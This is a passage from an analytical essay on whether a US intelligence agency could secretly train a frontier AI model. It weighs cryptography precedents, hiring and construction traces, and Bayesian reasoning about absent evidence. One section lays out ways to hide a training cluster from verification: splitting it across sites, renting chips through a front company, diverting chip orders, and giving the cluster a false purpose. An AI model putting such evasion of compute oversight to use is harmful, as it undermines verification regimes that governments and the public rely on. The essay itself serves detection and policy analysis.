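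Construction leaves paper records as well as visible changes to the ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends checking permits and company statements against satellite pictures, because neither is reliable alone. A building on a military base may have no local permit, but it would still need suppliers. Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. For reasons like these, the NSA's Utah data centre was never a secret. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013 that electrical failures were delaying its opening, and a Salt Lake City newspaper later obtained its water records.

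Hiring is the last obvious sign of a secret training run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the people who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so former colleagues would probably notice a secret laboratory's recruiting.

Together, these traces make a secret run much harder to hide only if they are independent. If there are five independent traces and outsiders have a 30% chance of noticing each, the chance that they miss all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. But a single arrangement, such as putting the chips inside a classified data centre that a trusted contractor was already building, could hide the sales, the power and the construction together. If outsiders were left with only one 30% chance of noticing the project, they would miss it 70% of the time.

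### Ways to hide a cluster

An agency could spread the work over several sites, but the chips would have to keep sharing corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of corrections is about two terabytes and takes almost three minutes to send over a fast line of 100 gigabits a second. Chips in one building exchange corrections every few seconds. Newer methods avoid such frequent exchanges between sites by letting each site train on its own for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, though this makes training somewhat less efficient.

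Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about methods that would let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. This is one reason they prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. The example would need 32 groups of that size, each drawing only 7 MW, below the level at which Clymer's program worked. But each of the 32 sites would need its own guards and technicians, any of whom could reveal the project.

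The agency could also rent chips through a front company. At $2 per chip-hour, 160,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $700 million, instead of the $8 billion needed to buy them. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing probably goes to work other than frontier models, so the agency could hide its run among ordinary commercial jobs. It could train the model on public web pages, keeping secrets off the rented chips, then move the weights to an air-gapped network before adding its intercepts. However, the cloud company would know that a customer had rented an enormous number of chips for three months, and because chips are scarce, other customers might ask why they could not rent them. Renting still seems the most practical way to hide a single run, but it works less well for years of experiments.

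Diverting chips would be slower. An agency could buy a few thousand at a time through different companies, or order more than it needed for an unclassified project and keep the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small quantities of chips are easier to take unnoticed. Diverting 160,000 chips this way would require dozens of such orders, and the maker would have good reason to ask about them because the United States restricts exports of these chips.

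The simplest method might be to give the cluster a false purpose. That purpose has to be believable for a cluster of that size, and Baker and colleagues give the example of a company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. For an intelligence agency, the best cover is now running commercial models. If Congress approves the $9 billion that the agencies want for chips, people will expect them to have large classified data centres full of Nvidia chips, and outsiders could not tell from a photograph whether those chips were running a commercial model or training a new one.

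Allowing for such methods, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The 90-day example is above that range but the year-long run is well inside it, so a state could plausibly hide a run on the scale of Grok 4 if it was willing to take a year. A run that beat the laboratories of late 2026 would probably be too big for any single hidden site, unless the agency also had a much more efficient method.

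### Who is watching whom

These estimates come from research on how states could check one another. Scher and Thiergart ask, in effect, how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping an agreement. Scher's methods for uncovering secret projects include interviews with researchers, international search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations. An American who wants to know what the NSA is doing has none of these tools. Several of the methods also depend on intelligence agencies, and the NSA would presumably do much of the monitoring for the United States.

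Citizens have some advantages over a foreign government. They can read local records, talk to electricians and ask their representatives, some of whom see the secret budget. Whistleblowers could help either group, but Scher imagines rewards and asylum for them, whereas someone who exposed a secret NSA project would risk prison. China could probably find a 225 MW site in Utah more easily than a journalist could, but it might keep quiet to avoid revealing how it knew.

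The published estimates therefore probably overstate what the American public would notice. The NSA might also detect a secret Chinese project without telling anyone. Private researchers can do some of this detection from abroad. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, though Huawei had not been hiding the site from satellites.

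### The shortage of chips

The reports that the agencies lack chips come from a *New York Times* article of May 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Ynet's *Not tanks or jets* also credits the news site The Information, so at least two organisations had heard about the request, though possibly from the same officials.

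The article specifies, as most later summaries do not, that the agencies could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions needed Grace Blackwell chips. Mythos ran better on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. Partly to get around the shortage, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the NSA keep using Anthropic's model despite the Pentagon's ban. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate agreement even with the chips. The White House complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not deny the shortage.

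A hidden cluster of Grace Blackwells is hard to reconcile with this account, but a hidden cluster of H100s is easier, because those are the older chips the agencies were trying to replace. The example run uses H100s, so the shortage does not directly contradict it. Still, an agency with 160,000 H100s would have been well placed to ask OpenAI to adapt its model, since running a model slowly is better than not running it, and would have had less need for an exception that embarrassed the Pentagon.

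According to the article, the agencies could have worked on some problems over unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centres, but former officials said that this might expose secrets. An agency with that concern would presumably also worry about training a secret model in a commercial data centre. That makes the rental plan somewhat less likely, although training data copied from the public web would reveal less than questions about a target.

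### Work that needs no large cluster

None of this applies to an agency that only wants to use or adapt a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary servers could run it for a small team. A hundred chips would serve many more people and fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment outside.

Fine-tuning takes more, but not much more. To train the same model further on ten billion tokens of intercepted conversations, an agency would need

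6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²² FLOP

and a thousand chips could do that in under two days. They would draw about 1 MW and use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as hospitals and supermarkets. No satellite would pick out the building, and the NSA has plenty of buildings that already use more power.

Developing a new method takes even less computing power. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight chips would do that many operations in less than four days, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster. But people who build these models report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. An agency could therefore keep a promising method secret for years, but it would have to order chips to test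 whether the method worked at the scale of Grok 4.

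## Whether the history of cryptography carries over to AI

People who suspect a secret AI lead seldom point to a building or a budget line. They usually argue from precedent:

1. Intelligence agencies were once years ahead of outsiders in cryptography.
2. They got ahead because they had first pick of the talent, the research was cheap, they could hold back publication, and they needed neither customers nor outside data.
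3. The same conditions hold for AI.
4. An agency therefore probably has a hidden lead in AI.

The first step is true, but the known leads ranged from three months to about sixteen years, and outsiders had some of the ideas first. The second step explains a handful of cases after the fact, though each condition probably did help. The third step is the most doubtful.

### Talent and cheap research

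Around 1980, only a few dozen people did open research in cryptography, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). A single department of the NSA's research directorate would have outnumbered them if it was then the size that MIT Technology Review later reported. A mathematician who wanted to work on ciphers full-time had few places to go besides the NSA.

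AI companies employ most of the experts in the field and pay far more than the government can. The NSA may still get first pick of some pure mathematicians, but this helps it more with finding unpublished ideas than with training models.

The government also did not pay for the early work on AI. Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's top adviser on AI, said in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, that AI is basically the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department did not fund. He said that funding nuclear weapons, radar and the early internet gave the government an understanding of those technologies and some power over where they went, neither of which it has by default with AI.

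Buchanan's interview is also modest evidence against the existence of a secret government model better than the companies' own. He had worked in a secure room for four years, and he approached Klein to warn people about the systems that were coming. He based the warning on trends he had followed in the White House and on what the companies were telling him. He would have been an obvious person to tell if the government had a better model, though he could not have mentioned it on a podcast.

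AI only partly meets the condition that research be cheap. Other mathematicians could check Clifford Cocks's public-key scheme on paper. An idea for training a model may also cost little to come up with, but someone has to pay for a large experiment to find out whether it works.

Low research costs alone never gave anyone a lead, because outsiders could work cheaply too, as Diffie and Hellman did. Low costs favoured the agencies only while few outsiders cared about the subject, which is no longer true even in cryptography, as Mythos's attack on HAWK showed.

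### Attempts to hold back publication

The American government tried to keep cryptography out of the open literature and mostly failed. According to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes, the NSA regarded the Diffie–Hellman key exchange as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had invented it without seeing classified documents.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that publishing research on encryption might break the law on arms exports. The institute had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on related work. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found out that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal and that the university would defend him, but could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students let him present their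 papers that October, because a prosecution would have been harder on them than on a professor. The government took no action.

Meyer had acted on his own, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), a staff report on the NSA's conduct. The staff also considered the rules so vague that the uncertainty alone could discourage research.

The next case was official. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. About six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order. If he described the invention to anyone except federal agents, he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order had no stated duration or appeal procedure. Thousands of secrecy orders were in force at the time, but this one caused an uproar, and the government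 withdrew it in June 1978. Three engineers in Seattle, who had received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler, were free to sell it by October.

Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for a more dependable approach, and first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons. The NSA's history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the Pentagon more control. The bill also came rather late, since *Scientific American* had described RSA in August 1977 and 7,000 people had written to MIT for the technical report.

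Inman settled for a voluntary scheme. From the early 1980s, authors could send the NSA a paper on cryptography when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes. Davida, who sat on the committee that designed the scheme, cast the only vote against it because he feared it would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and objected to two, and it resolved both cases with the authors. The agency still worried that it would miss a "blockbuster" paper. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because people had found so many uses for cryptography.

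The NSA also tried to influence who received research money. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of two proposed projects would harm national security. The proposals came from Adleman and Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. The foundation funded both anyway. Its grant to Adleman required him to hand over any result that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest's grant.

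The policy became clearer in September 1985, when President Reagan signed the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covers government-funded basic and applied research at universities and laboratories that scientists would normally publish. Agencies must leave the results unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, they must classify the work, preferably before awarding the grant, rather than impose a vaguer restriction. The directive makes an exception for restrictions in other laws, presumably including the export law that Meyer had cited. *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained of a loophole at the time, in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, but the Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy in a memo that the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms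 that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

The NSA could not hold back publication even in cryptography, a tiny field that it understood better than anyone. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the voluntary review scheme might not suit other sciences, because few were as small or had an agency as well qualified to judge the papers. Academic AI research is far larger, and nobody could review it all before publication.

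The laboratories, by contrast, already keep their best methods secret. The 1985 directive does not protect their work, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research. A government that wanted to keep a training method secret would need to persuade a few companies rather than thousands of professors. OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted the government about what to disclose of their recent attacks on encryption. This kind of secrecy keeps a method from the public and other countries, but it does not put an agency ahead of the company that invented the method.

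### Andreessen's claim about classified mathematics

After the 2024 election, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described a White House meeting in a Free Press interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He claimed that Biden officials had told him the government removed whole areas of physics from open research during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. Some people take this as a sign that the government is already doing secret AI research.

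His business partner Ben Horowitz, who was also there, gave his account to AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. Horowitz had argued that AI is mathematics, so restricting models would mean outlawing mathematics. An official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and said that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, the official was asserting a power in response to a provocative argument, not announcing a plan.

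Klein played Buchanan a clip of a different part of Andreessen's story, in which officials said they would allow only two or three large AI companies and no start-ups. The clip did not include the remark about classification, and Buchanan did not address it. He said he had met Andreessen once, and pointed to several Biden policies meant to encourage competition. In March 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, reposted Andreessen's criticisms with the comment "True", according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks had not worked for Biden, so his agreement adds little evidence for Andreessen's account.

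The conversation probably took place in some form, since two people who were there remember it similarly. But they run the same firm, invest in AI start-ups and opposed Biden's policies. Even if Andreessen's version is exact, it is slight evidence against a secret lead, because a threat to classify the mathematics of AI implies that the mathematics was still public at the time of the meeting in May 2024. The official would also have needed a law to classify it, and Inman had failed to get one for cryptography.

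### Customers and outside data

Code-breakers work on intercepted messages, which an agency collects anyway, and GCHQ's mathematicians could work for years without a customer. AI companies need customers, mainly to pay for the chips. Customers also reveal a model's faults by using it for more kinds of work than any test covers. The NSA's own analysts could find many faults, but they could not finance a new model every year. The rules on Americans' data also make it awkward for the agency to copy the public web for training.

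This is the condition most likely to favour the agencies again. An agency could secretly write its own training problems with answers that a computer can check, and it would be especially good at writing problems about ciphers and computer networks. It would still need a capable model to start from, which it would have to train itself or get from a company.

### The one-way flow of knowledge

The best argument for a hidden lead, which does not depend on those four conditions, is that agencies read everything outsiders publish and release very little of their own work. An agency therefore knows whatever the public knows plus whatever it has discovered itself, so in principle it can never be behind the open literature.

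An intelligence agency can read published research while keeping its own work secret. In the 1970s, this meant an agency could hardly be behind anyone in cryptography, because most outside researchers published their results. Today, AI laboratories also read what others publish and withhold their best work, so whether an agency is ahead depends on whether its secret methods are better than theirs. The laboratories employ far more people to look for new methods.

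An agency could get round this by learning the laboratories' secrets. It tests their models, and engineers from one laboratory have reportedly worked inside the NSA. Buchanan said that people at the right San Francisco house parties discuss their companies' techniques. A foreign agency could also steal a company's model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that a company may be unable to protect its weights from a determined state without government help. Such help might bring an agency's staff inside the company.

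An agency that stole a laboratory's weights would only match that laboratory. To get ahead, it would have to combine the secrets of several. Suppose three laboratories each have a method, unknown to the others, that halves the operations needed to train a model. If the savings multiply, an agency that knew all three methods would need only an eighth of the operations. It could then replace the 160,000-chip cluster in the earlier example with one of 20,000 chips, costing about $1 billion. This is the most plausible way for an agency to overtake everyone, but it would require three successful thefts or leaks, methods that work well together, and a large training run. The NSA would also have to take secrets from American companies, which is legally much harder than spying on foreigners.

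An intelligence agency can have access to a secret without recognising its value. The NSA reviewed and approved the grant proposal that paid for Rivest's work on RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Something similar seems to have happened with language models, whose rapid progress surprised the NSA's head of research even though he could read the same papers as everyone else.

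The agencies' unusual data is the other real advantage that they have kept, though it helps mostly with narrow systems.

### Power over the companies

A state that can compel a company to work for it, or cut off the company's other customers, has less reason to build something better itself. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services. Read literally, the act might allow the president to direct so many chips to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether that would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

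The government has already used milder powers. By May 2026 it was deciding who got access to the most advanced systems (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026), and it has since restricted some models outright. GCHQ could not do this in 1970 because nobody outside the agency had invented public-key encryption. There was no company to pressure, so its mathematicians had to invent it themselves.

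This power weakens the argument from precedent more for the NSA than for other agencies. Britain and Israel cannot compel an American laboratory to do anything. Unit 8200 started training its own Arabic model after OpenAI refused to give it direct access. An agency in that position has a stronger motive to build its own model, but usually less money.

### How quickly a lead wears off

A secret about a cipher keeps its value for as long as people use the cipher. Wallerstein wrote that in 1982 the NSA was designing code equipment to last until 2030, and that some of the machines then in use dated from shortly after the Second World War. An agency that found a flaw in such a machine could exploit it for decades.

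A secret about training models loses its value much faster, because the laboratories' training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. Suppose an agency has a method that needs a fifth of the usual operations. If it also has as many chips as the largest laboratory, it is about a year ahead. If it has a fifth as many chips, it is only level. To match Cocks's lead of three years and five months, it would need an advantage of

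5^3.4 ≈ 240

from better methods, more chips or both. Even this is too generous to the agency, since the laboratories' methods are improving as well.

The cost of chips, federal limits on pay and rules on data would each slow an agency down, and delay matters more in AI than in cryptography. A mathematician could spend three years finding an attack on a cipher and still be the first to find it, but a model equal to today's best would be obsolete if it took three years to train.

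### What silence is worth

So far no document, witness or satellite picture has revealed a secret frontier model. How strongly this counts against there being one depends on how likely a secret project was to leave a trace. Someone who starts with a 5% probability that a project exists has odds of 1 to 19. Finding no trace lowers those odds to 1 to 190 if a project had a 90% chance of leaving one, but only to about 1 to 21 if the chance was 10%.

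| Chance that a project would show itself | Probability after silence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often secret AI projects come to light, because the ones that stay hidden can't be counted. The table shows that two people can agree on the starting probability and on the absence of evidence, yet reach estimates almost ten times apart. They disagree about how easy such a project is to hide, which they can at least debate using figures for chips and electricity.

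Finding no evidence also changes the relative likelihood of different secrets. Suppose the 5% consists of a 2.5% chance of a huge training run, which a search would detect nine times in ten, and a 2.5% chance of an unpublished idea, which it would detect one time in ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a training run falls to about 0.3% and the chance of an unpublished idea to about 2.3%, so the idea is nine times as likely.

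Rumours should be weighed in the same way. If stories of a secret model would circulate 30% of the time without one, and almost always with one, hearing such a story roughly triples the odds that the model exists, raising a 5% probability to about 15%. But stories about secret government technology are so common that 30% is probably too low, which would make the true effect smaller.

### Flerov and the missing fission papers

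In one famous case, a lack of publications revealed secret research. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He became an air force lieutenant during the war but kept up with uranium research when he could. According to the Linda Hall Library, he noticed in 1942 that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years, and concluded that their scientists must be working on a bomb. An encyclopedia entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, records that he wrote to leading scientists and officials, including Stalin.

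He was right about the Americans and the British. According to a review in the journal *Inference*, Glenn Seaborg's group in California had discovered plutonium and sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war. German scientists were studying fission too, though they never came close to a bomb.

Flerov's reasoning uses the same rule as the table, but he expected to see something different. If no secret AI project exists, outsiders expect to find no trace of one, so finding none is unsurprising. Flerov expected a steady supply of fission papers unless there was a secret bomb project. Fission was the most exciting subject in physics and many groups had been publishing on it, so the sudden disappearance of their papers needed an explanation.

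The journals' silence also had an innocent explanation, since the war had moved many physicists to radar and other weapons. Suppose Flerov had begun with odds of 1 to 4 that somebody was building a bomb. If a bomb project was certain to cause the silence, and the war alone had a one in five chance of causing it, the silence would have multiplied his odds by five, to 5 to 4, or 56%. That is a strong hint but not proof, and Stalin did not rely on it alone. According to the Wilson Center, both his scientists and spies' reports prodded him to begin a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The army released Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

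Missing publications would be weaker evidence of a secret government project in AI, because the laboratories also keep their own research secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method for commercial and safety reasons. If a promising line of research had a 90% chance of disappearing into a company even without a government project, its disappearance would multiply the odds of such a project by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, compared with a factor of five in Flerov's case.

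A researcher's disappearance is harder to mask than an absence of papers. A researcher who joins a laboratory stops publishing, but her former colleagues usually know where she went, and the laboratory eventually releases a product. The physicists at Los Alamos had no public employer and no product to announce. The closest modern equivalent would be several well-known AI researchers who stopped publishing and joined no company. In pure mathematics and academic cryptography, where most people still publish, missing papers might be noticeable.
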